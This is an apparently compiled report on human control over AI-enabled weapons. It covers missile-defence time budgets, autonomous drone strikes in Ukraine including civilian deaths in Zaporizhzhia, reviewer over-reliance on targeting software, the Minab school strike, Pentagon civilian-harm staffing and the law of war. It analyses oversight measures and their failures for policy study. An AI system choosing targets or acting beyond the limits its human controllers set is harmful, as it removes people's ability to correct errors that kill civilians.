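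Official limits can also be looser than they sound. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* reports that guidance for immigration officers puts the acceptable rate of false alerts at generally 0.1% or lower. Parliament's science research office, POST, records that 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, or 0.0003% of faces scanned, which implies about 3.3 million faces. If the 0.1% limit also refers to faces scanned, it would have allowed about 3,300 false alerts over the same number of scans, more than the 2,067 true ones.

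In a war, the people most at risk from a false positive have no say in how sure a system must be. The law on testing weapons and on resolving doubt about a target limits what a commander may choose, but it sets no numerical threshold. Someone senior enough to answer for the result should therefore decide, before an operation starts, how many missed targets would be as bad as one wrong strike, and record that ratio. Otherwise an officer under pressure to find more targets can lower the threshold without anyone having decided that wrong strikes now matter less.

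The cut-off score can change even when the relative weight given to each kind of mistake stays fixed. If intelligence shows that an attack is under way, a larger share of the tracks on a radar screen are hostile, so the same score corresponds to a higher probability that a track is hostile. Lowering the cut-off is then a response to evidence rather than a greater willingness to accept mistakes. To tell the two apart, a commander could have intelligence staff estimate the base rate (the share of tracks that are hostile) and leave the weights to the person who approved them.

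Requiring permission to change a threshold also slows the change. A rule that officers may always raise a threshold but need approval to lower it would suit target lists, where delay usually does little harm. It would suit a ship under missile attack much less well, because a higher threshold lets more missiles through and the crew may have only seconds to lower it. For missile defence, commanders would do better to approve several settings in advance, each with its own test results, and specify when a crew may switch between them.

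## What replaces override when there is no time or no radio link?

A ship's crew can approve each shot at an incoming missile only if they have time to decide, and a drone pilot can call off an attack only while the radio link works. Without that time or link, people must set rules and limits before the machine acts, when they know less about what it will encounter.

### A time budget for a ship under attack

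A sea-skimming missile stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, put that horizon at about 10 nautical miles. A missile flying at half a nautical mile per second, about Mach 2.7, hits the ship 20 seconds after it appears. The engineers estimate that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, and conclude that the ship needs an automatic mode.

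The crew doesn't get all of those 20 seconds. Let R be the detection range, v the missile's speed, d the closest distance at which the ship can safely destroy it, u the interceptor's average speed and c the time needed to track and classify the missile. The time left for a person to decide is then

(R − d) / v − d / u − c.

The first term is how long the missile takes to reach the closest safe distance, and the second is how long the interceptor takes to get there. The table assumes that the closest safe distance is 1 mile, the interceptor is as fast as the Mach 2.7 missile, and tracking and classification take 4 seconds.

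| Missile speed | Detection to impact | Time left to decide | Missiles one officer could approve in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | 61 seconds | 48 seconds | 3 |
| Mach 2 | 27 seconds | 19 seconds | 1 |
| Mach 2.7 | 20 seconds | 12 seconds | 0 |

(The last column assumes that the missiles arrive together and that each decision takes 15 seconds.)

On these assumptions, the crew cannot approve each engagement individually if a missile flies faster than about Mach 2.3 or if four slow missiles arrive at once. Earlier detection would give them much more time. If another ship or an aircraft detected the fastest missile at 30 miles, the crew would have 52 seconds.

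The time available also allows only one shot at each missile, while Prengaman and colleagues think a ship typically needs three. If each shot works 80% of the time, firing once at each of two missiles stops both 64% of the time, and firing three times at each stops both 98% of the time. An officer could save time by approving fire at the whole group, but would no longer judge each track separately.

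### How crews supervise close-in defences

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for targets, evaluates them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, all by itself. At 4,500 rounds a minute, it would empty its magazine in about 21 seconds.

Crews supervise automatic ship-defense weapons mainly through rules they set in advance. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* calls this "preestablished doctrine" and recommends it over trying to react to each threat in real time. A rule might allow automatic fire at any track that is within 8 miles, below 300 feet, faster than 400 knots, closing on the ship and sending no friendly signal. The system may not fire automatically in a protected zone, such as a corridor for returning aircraft. The crew also has a stop control.

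The example rule would not have triggered fire on Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying too high and too slowly to match it. A preset rule also stays the same during a gun battle, when people may become more suspicious. But the rule would give less protection to a jet descending towards a carrier, because the jet is low, fast and heading for the ships. Its safety would depend on staying in its corridor and sending its identification signal, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to do either.

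The stop control has to work within the same time limit. If the system launches 4 seconds after detecting the Mach 2.7 missile, the interceptor meets it 8 seconds later, so the crew has 12 seconds from detection to intercept. That is too little time to investigate an unfamiliar track, but someone who already knows that a friendly jet is approaching may have time to use the stop control.

The more important decision is therefore when to switch the automatic mode on. A crew can leave it off when it is needed or switch it on when it is unsafe. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In a 1994 exercise off Taiwan, the Phalanx on the frigate Cheng Kung shot down the Learjet that was towing practice targets, killing all four people on board. Investigators blamed a series of human errors.

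Prengaman and colleagues would set a separate error limit for each automatic action, based on the harm it could do. For example, pointing a tracking radar at a false target matters much less than launching a missile at it. They also warn that frequent false targets could make commanders unwilling to use the automatic mode at all, as false alarms did with the F-16's ground warnings.

The Pentagon now cites speed as a reason for autonomy well beyond missile defence. In its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Speed is a sound reason for autonomy against a missile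 20 seconds away, but a weak one for a planned strike on a building, where the attacker chooses the timing.

### Drones under jamming

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The usual remedy is "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator picks the target on video and software then steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone struck what was probably a Russian tank this way, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

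Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests, drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. The operator still makes a judgment about that particular vehicle, but does so 18 seconds before the drone hits it.

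#### The ten drones

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier that had gone much further. Ten quadcopters attacked with no video feed or connection to an operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a mode in which AI searched for people, buildings and vehicles to attack. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

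The evidence for the killings is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, no recording of the attacks exists, and Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about it. The Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) says that the drones did not come from his company and that the dead looked much like other Russian soldiers killed by ordinary drones. The resemblance only weakly supports his account, because ordinary drones could have killed these men too. According to Salon, some reports say the drones were following a preset program, so they may not have chosen their targets.

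The test probably took place, since Kokhanovskyy described it at a Ukrainian embassy event where officials were explaining that Ukraine forbids AI to make the final decision to attack. But even if he is right about the deaths, nobody knows what, if anything, most of the ten drones hit.

In July, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had carried out strikes on occupied Crimea using a drone that chose its own targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced the drone.

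#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

There is better evidence for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, none of them transmitting radio signals. One crashed into an apartment building, and the blast killed three people who had taken cover there: Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and a student aged 19, Tetiana Bubynets.

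Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators told The New York Times that the drone was autonomous, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Each carried a small Nvidia computer, which Ukrainian officials said was unencrypted. Specialists found terrain images on it for navigation, and code listing the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. They believe operators sent the drone to the station and its software then picked a target there, probably propane tanks.

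The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drones after launch. It doesn't show that the software chose a target, because a drone can also fly to a fixed point without a link. The evidence for target selection is the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian specialists' description. Reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The reporters' article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

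Five days before the deaths, BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) reported that another Molniya drone without an antenna had struck a site in Ukraine.

Experts differ on how autonomous the attack was. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist writing in Salon, calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomy, because people chose the station and software chose only the final aim point. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. They mostly disagree about whether the station or the tanks should count as the target. Either way, no one could override the drone. The deaths reportedly happened because the drone failed to steer around a building near the station.

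### Limits set before launch

Operators who expect to lose contact with a drone can restrict it in advance, starting with the types of target it may attack. A drone limited to tanks should not attack a bus if its classifier works, but it may still attack a captured tank with a friendly crew, or one whose crew is surrendering. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently also had a list of target types, which seems to have included propane tanks, ordinary civilian equipment at a petrol station.

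Limiting where the drone can operate keeps it away from places where its operators expect civilians. The limit fails if civilians have moved into the permitted area since the last survey, or if the drone gets lost. Jamming makes getting lost more likely because it can block satellite navigation as well as the radio link.

A time limit gives an autonomous weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone looking for missile launchers passes 50 civilian vehicles in an hour, and its classifier has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. If it finds no real launcher, the chance that it attacks at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In a six-minute search it would pass about five vehicles, which lowers the chance to about 10%. Six minutes is still more than enough time for civilians to walk up to a legitimate target.

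Operators can also program a drone to return or destroy itself if it loses its link. This stops it from attacking unsupervised, but it also lets the enemy defeat the drone by jamming it. A returning drone may lead the enemy to its operators, and one that destroys itself over a town may hurt someone below. A drone that never had a link can only use a timer or a boundary as its trigger. The mechanism may also fail, and several of the Zaporizhzhia drones did not explode even on arrival.

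Russian officials describe human control partly as the ability to deactivate a weapon or limit its targets, according to Salon. Operators can limit the targets of a drone without an antenna, but nobody can deactivate it in flight.

### One person supervising many drones

A working link does not guarantee control if one person has too many drones to watch. If each drone needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, one person can handle at most 20 drones, and only if the decisions are evenly spaced. They seldom would be, because drones that attack together need decisions at the same time.

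Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If all 64 reached their targets within two minutes, one operator would have less than two seconds for each approval. In January, Chinese state television showed more than 200 drones that it said a single soldier controlled. Nobody has independently verified this claim. Looking at each drone for five seconds would take one soldier about 17 minutes.

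One person in charge of so many drones would have to approve attacks by group, such as "all hostile drones in this sector". Such an order is a preset limit on target type and area, even though a person gives it during the battle. Group approval is easier to justify for interceptors, whose targets usually have nobody on board, than for drones that attack vehicles or buildings.

### Automated cyber defence

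Security software can cut a computer off from its network as soon as it detects signs of an intruder, which may be long before an analyst looks at the alert. If wrongly isolating a laptop does a fiftieth of the harm of leaving an intruder on it, isolation is justified under the earlier threshold formula once the probability of an intruder reaches 1/51, or about 2%. A wrong isolation does little harm because, unlike a strike, it can be undone by a technician reconnecting the laptop.

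A reversible action can still do permanent harm while it lasts. Isolating the server that supplies a ship's radar picture during an attack could lead to the loss of the ship, even if someone restores the connection a minute later. An enemy might also fake signs of an intrusion to make the defender shut down its own network. A sensible policy would be to isolate ordinary computers automatically and have a person review each case afterwards, but to require human approval before isolating the few machines that a unit cannot fight without.

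### Is giving up the link justified?

Drones that need no radio link have military advantages. There is no link for the enemy to jam or trace back to the operator. An army may also need fewer people to fly them, which matters to Ukraine. The case for acting without human approval is stronger still for a ship facing fast missiles, because the crew could not approve each shot in time.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the main objection to relying on limits set in advance. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier on the spot uses behaviour and context to judge which. Someone setting a drone's limits an hour earlier cannot know that the child will be there.

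His own experience complicates the argument. In 2009 he authorised fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. His claim that AI can never make such judgments goes beyond his evidence, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly ran on a computer that sells from $249 and could recognise a few kinds of object, so it could not judge what people near those objects were doing.

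An army can keep a drone both useful and supervised despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine both use last-mile autonomy, in which an operator picks the target before the link fails and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. Russia was also the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. The cable limits the drone's range but keeps a pilot in control until impact. Where either method would work, jamming is a poor reason to let the drone choose its target.

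A radio link might not have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia. A pilot watching the video might have noticed them and turned the drone away. But the operators had sent the drones to a petrol station in a city, so a pilot might equally have steered round the apartment building and hit the station as planned.

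## Which designs, training and staffing help people catch machine errors?

A pilot with a working radio link can turn a drone away only if they notice that something is wrong. Armed forces can make that more likely through what they show on the screen, how they train operators and how many they employ. A remedy is useful if it helps people override wrong recommendations without making them override many more right ones. Most of the experiments below used civilian tasks, so they are better evidence that a remedy can work than of how well it would work in a targeting cell.

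### Confidence, dates and explanations

A confidence score is more useful alongside a measure of how closely the case resembles the system's training data. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, the reliability score was low when an image differed from the AI's training images. One image had a cancer score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. An analyst who saw similar scores for a vehicle would know to distrust the high confidence score.

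The experiment also tested five ways of introducing people to the AI. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of each case matched the AI's performance. But the set of 15 cases that people happened to see explained substantially more of the variation. A briefing on a system's weaknesses probably matters less than the cases an analyst then works on.

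Words that express confidence can also mislead. If an analyst writes "likely" to mean 60% and the commander reads it as 90%, the commander will be too sure. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, concluded that the work might not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disagreed but supplied no new evidence.

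Showing the age of the evidence would have addressed the error at Minab more directly, but only if reviewers saw the date of the newest picture or report that someone had actually examined. A "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuringly recent, because staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting its label. Reviewers may ignore even the right date, as officials reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike. A stricter design would block approval until someone had opened a recent image. For a list with 50 stale records, at ten minutes per check, that would add about eight hours of work.

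Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A system can produce reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people may take the reasons as a sign of competence. Even an accurate explanation can mislead people. "The database lists this site as a Revolutionary Guard facility" would have accurately explained why the Minab school was on the list, and it would have made the school seem a more convincing target.

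Accuracy figures can hide this drawback. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates by ten percentage points, the reviewer accepts nine more right recommendations and one more wrong one. Accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, but the explanations do more harm than good if wrongly approving a strike is more than nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. The same caution applies to the Israeli experiment, in which extra detail closed the gap in approvals between AI and human intelligence.

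An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than answering the original question. If software marks the part of an image that it took for a launch tube, an analyst can look there and see that it is actually a drainpipe. A summary of classified reports is much harder to check unless it links each statement to its source.

### Judging first and waiting

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. According to earlier research that Ventura and colleagues cite, this reduces over-reliance and can improve the joint result, even when the AI also gives explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request, with 199 people choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with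 simply giving explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a unit that chooses software by asking its users may choose a design that does less to prevent over-reliance.

Making a judgment before seeing the machine's advice does not help much if people have nothing to check the advice against. In the drone experiment with the robot, civilians recorded their own answer first and still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. For a planned strike, a reviewer would need a current, unlabeled image and a neutral question, such as "What is this building?" Asking the reviewer to confirm a target reveals the machine's answer.

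A forced delay has the same weakness, because a reviewer can spend it waiting for the button to work. It also takes up scarce time. According to a calculation in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision if reviewers handle them one at a time. A 30-second pause would use more than a third of that.

Planned strikes offer the best opportunity to slow down. According to NDTV, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished them from strikes on targets that forces identify during combat. She thought haste was especially hard to justify when a country chooses to start the operation.

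### Training that includes failures

Training can expose people to a machine's failures before lives depend on noticing them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and civilian.

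Teaching people about automation bias may prevent only some errors. In a civilian flight simulation published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that this training led people to follow fewer wrong directives but did not help them notice events the automated aid had missed. The training might therefore have done little to help staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence and took the lack of a warning as a good sign.

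Practice at correcting a machine can also lower trust too far. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on civilian tasks. In the first, some people corrected the boxes that software had drawn around objects in pictures, while others only said whether its answers were right. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Telling people that their feedback was improving the system made no significant difference. Everyone thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

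The other two experiments used a more subjective task, in which people adjusted the list of words that best indicated a text's topic. Correcting the system did not lower their trust in it, and they thought it was improving when it was not. An analyst who spends weeks fixing Maven's yellow boxes might therefore trust its detections too little, while one who edits its written assessments might trust those too much. Honeycutt and colleagues did not test soldiers, but the difference between the tasks is a good reason to measure trust separately for each job a system does.

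Trainees should learn how often the system fails. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a realistic course would need about 500 cases to show five errors, so instructors have to show errors more often than they occur and tell trainees the true rate. They also have to teach what the errors look like. After 2003, Patriot crews learned to question their system but still made the same kinds of mistakes in later tests.

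### A second reviewer or a red team

A second reviewer who watches the same screen adds little. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong directives. Giving the second person different information would be better. One analyst could review the target folder while another received only the coordinates and used new images, maps and business listings to work out what was there. Any disagreement would then be informative, because neither analyst would have seen the other's evidence.

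A red team is a group whose job is to challenge a plan and the assumptions behind it. Its members have permission to object, which an ordinary reviewer may lack, but they are arguing on instruction. In a civilian experiment published in 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people who really disagreed stimulated better problem-solving than a devil's advocate did. A red team should therefore look for its own evidence, which may give its members real doubts about the plan.

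US Central Command included red-team analysts, along with analysts who studied the civilian surroundings, in the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen that began in 2024, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). This shows that red teams can operate in a real campaign, but not how many errors they caught. The Army had also revived a red-team school, whose first course ran for about six weeks in 2023, but it later stopped paying for the instructors.

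### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

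Some of the new data may not be new. The Department of War report describes a map layer on civilians that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre built for Maven in the year to September 2025, months before the war. The centre also developed an AI assistant, and in an Army exercise a trial version connected to Maven cut the time staff needed to validate information on civilians by 97%. That saving is impressive if the checks remained as good, but the published figure measures only speed. The report covers a period before Minab, so it does not show whether Central Command used either tool in Iran.

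The most important limit on the changes is that Maven cannot correct the authoritative database. If Maven flags a school and reviewers remove it from today's list, the building can return to the next list with its old label unless someone also corrects the record. The same could happen after an analyst noticed the changes in 2019.

Responsibility for the new check also needs to be clear. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir's tools identify "factors that would disqualify a target", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Both statements can be true if the tool is an aid and the military is responsible for the check, but a similar arrangement reportedly failed at Minab.

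### Do AI checks add independent evidence?

An AI check adds independent evidence only to the extent that it uses information the first assessment did not. Software that rereads the same database entry will again identify the site as a naval facility. Comparing the target with a current satellite image or a public map is more promising. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested an automatic check against services such as Google Maps. Public maps would miss some schools, but their errors would be largely independent of those in a military database from the 1980s.

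A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a live red team that keeps testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A language model could be good at finding contradictions between documents, since it can read far more of them than a person can. It could not discover a physical change, such as a new fence, if none of the documents mentioned it. A second model reading the same documents would have the same limitation. The article also acknowledges the danger that AI may determine which options a commander sees.

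People may do less once software is also checking for errors, just as they may when the system itself is upgraded. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 60 of every 100 errors. A new AI check catches 40 first, leaving 60. If the reviewers relax and catch only 30% of those, they find 18, and the total falls to 58. In this example, the check helps only if reviewers still catch more than a third of the errors it misses. Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem, which is a reason to test it together with its users.

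### The inspector general's review of civilian-harm staffing

Many of these checks depend on specialists whom the Pentagon has been losing. Its 2022 plan on civilian harm set 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. In a review dated 13 May 2026, the DoD Inspector General found that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by that deadline. Earlier, in February 2025, the office had considered most of them mostly complete (seven according to the main text, six according to an appendix).

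That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed large cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, many staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped funding a shared data system for recording civilian harm. The civilian-protection centre shrank from about 40 people to nine, according to the Department of War report. Officials told Bloomberg that civilian-protection staff across the Pentagon had been cut by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people.

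The programme had problems before the cuts. Officials from 14 parts of the department reported difficulty hiring qualified people, and the committee did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024. Even if the money were restored, the system would not work immediately, because finding trained people takes time.

The DoD Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was meeting its legal duties, partly because the centre still had full-time staff, and rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance. Wes Bryant, a former chief of assessments at the centre, told The Intercept (2026) that it had "little to no influence" on operations. Bryant lost his job in the cuts, so he is not neutral, but the centre could have full-time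 staff and still have little influence.

Just Security notes concerns that the new inspector general may not be politically independent of the Trump administration. Any such bias would presumably favour the Pentagon, so it gives little reason to doubt a critical report. Lawmakers took the findings seriously. At a House hearing that week, the senior Democrat, Adam Smith, accused the Army of breaking the law, while Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). By August, it appeared that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

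The review's fieldwork ended five months before the strike on the school in Minab, so it cannot show that the cuts caused the strike, but it helps explain why no specialist looked at the site. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would have taken Central Command's one remaining team member 167 hours, compared with about 17 hours for the original team of ten.

### How to tell whether override works

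An armed force can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in their work. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A targeting unit could put false targets into exercises or into copies of real target lists that are not connected to any weapon. The planted errors should include old labels and missing warnings as well as obvious misidentifications, since reviewers may be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another.

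The test must also include valid targets, to measure wrongful vetoes. Suppose a team stops 30 of 50 planted errors and wrongly vetoes strikes on 5 of 50 valid targets. Its catch rate is 60% and its wrongful veto rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rates could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74% and from 3% to 22%. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the point at which the team's veto becomes worthwhile might be anywhere from when a wrong strike is about as bad as a missed valid target to when it is about nine times as bad. With 500 cases of each kind and the same observed rates, that range narrows to between about two and four and a half times as bad.

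Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and testers raise the rate to 6%, reviewers may become more alert than usual. Planting a few errors over several months would give a fairer result than planting many in one week. Testers should tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, so that the test doesn't lead them to underestimate the system's accuracy.

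Logs of how long each decision took can show when review has become a formality. If the median falls from four minutes to 20 seconds during an offensive, a commander should know before the target list is finished. But a long time does not prove a careful check, because an analyst may have left the folder open while doing something else. It helps to also record which images and reports the analyst opened and what the screen showed. War on the Rocks points out that the inquiry into a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what analysts saw and assumed, which is harder when nobody can trace how an AI reached its recommendation.

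Someone outside the unit should collect these figures. The committee overseeing the civilian-harm plan tracked progress with a tool that had each part of the department report on itself, and a Pentagon official admitted that its data was incomplete and inaccurate. Counts of civilian deaths are an essential check on the whole campaign, but they are a poor measure of how well people override AI. For example, Shabibi found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the total also depends on how many strikes commanders order and where.

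Finally, reviewers need protection when they stop a strike in good faith and turn out to be wrong. In the original veto example, only 24% of vetoes were correct, yet the operator was still worth having because the errors they caught were much worse than the ones they made. A commander who judged the operator by that figure alone might replace them, and the next operator would learn to approve more strikes. A fair assessment would weigh the harm prevented by correct vetoes against the harm caused by wrongful ones, and judge each decision on what the reviewer could have known at the time.

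## What human control do law and policy require?

The law of war requires armed forces to check their targets and to stop an attack they discover is mistaken, but no treaty requires a person to approve each shot. Armed forces decide for themselves whether to plant errors to test their reviewers or pay for a second reviewer. More specific rules come from national policy, voluntary declarations and, in one disputed case, a company's contract terms.

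### The law of war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the relevant rules. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review and need not publish it. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review.

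Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings such as homes and schools. Neither sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule on people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available. If an Israeli officer knew only that Lavender had marked a man and that about one mark in ten was wrong, it would be hard to call the doubt insubstantial while the intelligence behind the mark was available to read.

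This presumption differs from the threshold formula, which allows an attack on weaker evidence if the target is valuable enough. On the usual reading of the protocol, the attacker must first establish that the target is lawful, and may consider its value only afterwards, when weighing it against the expected civilian harm.

The presumption also helps only if someone has a doubt. The reviewers at Minab reportedly had none, so Article 57 matters more in that case. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. States generally take "feasible" to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances. A ship's crew with 12 seconds can do very little, but planners who choose the date of a first strike can do much more, and they have a weak excuse if they leave too little time.

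Under the same article, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This is the closest the law of war comes to a duty to override. It applies once someone learns of the mistake and can still act, and it doesn't expressly require weapons to be recallable. Armies have long fired shells they cannot recall, but much more can change during the hour a drone may spend searching than in the minute or so before a shell lands.

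None of these articles mentions a human operator. Article 57 does refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are presumably people. The UN's position is that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). But a commander who sets a drone's target types and search area an hour before an attack may well count as the person who decided on it.

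More than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine, have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, which grows out of consistent state practice, still binds those three and includes much the same duties to verify targets and cancel mistaken attacks. The United States long disputed that customary law also included the presumption of civilian status, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

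### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Neither did the original 2012 version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out.

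The scrutiny a weapon gets depends on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. Under these definitions, a drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres to a vehicle its operator picked is semi-autonomous, while one that looks for any tank in an area is autonomous. A weapon ordered to shoot down "all hostile drones in this sector" is probably autonomous too, even if a person gives the order during the battle.

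The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver.

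Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided that the intended targets are objects such as missiles. Phalanx and Patriot both fit this description well, although Patriot shot down two friendly jets by mistake in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's testing, which would probably do more to prevent such errors than approval by three more officials.

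The tests must be realistic and assume an enemy who adapts, and developers must test again after changing the software. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so someone still has to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

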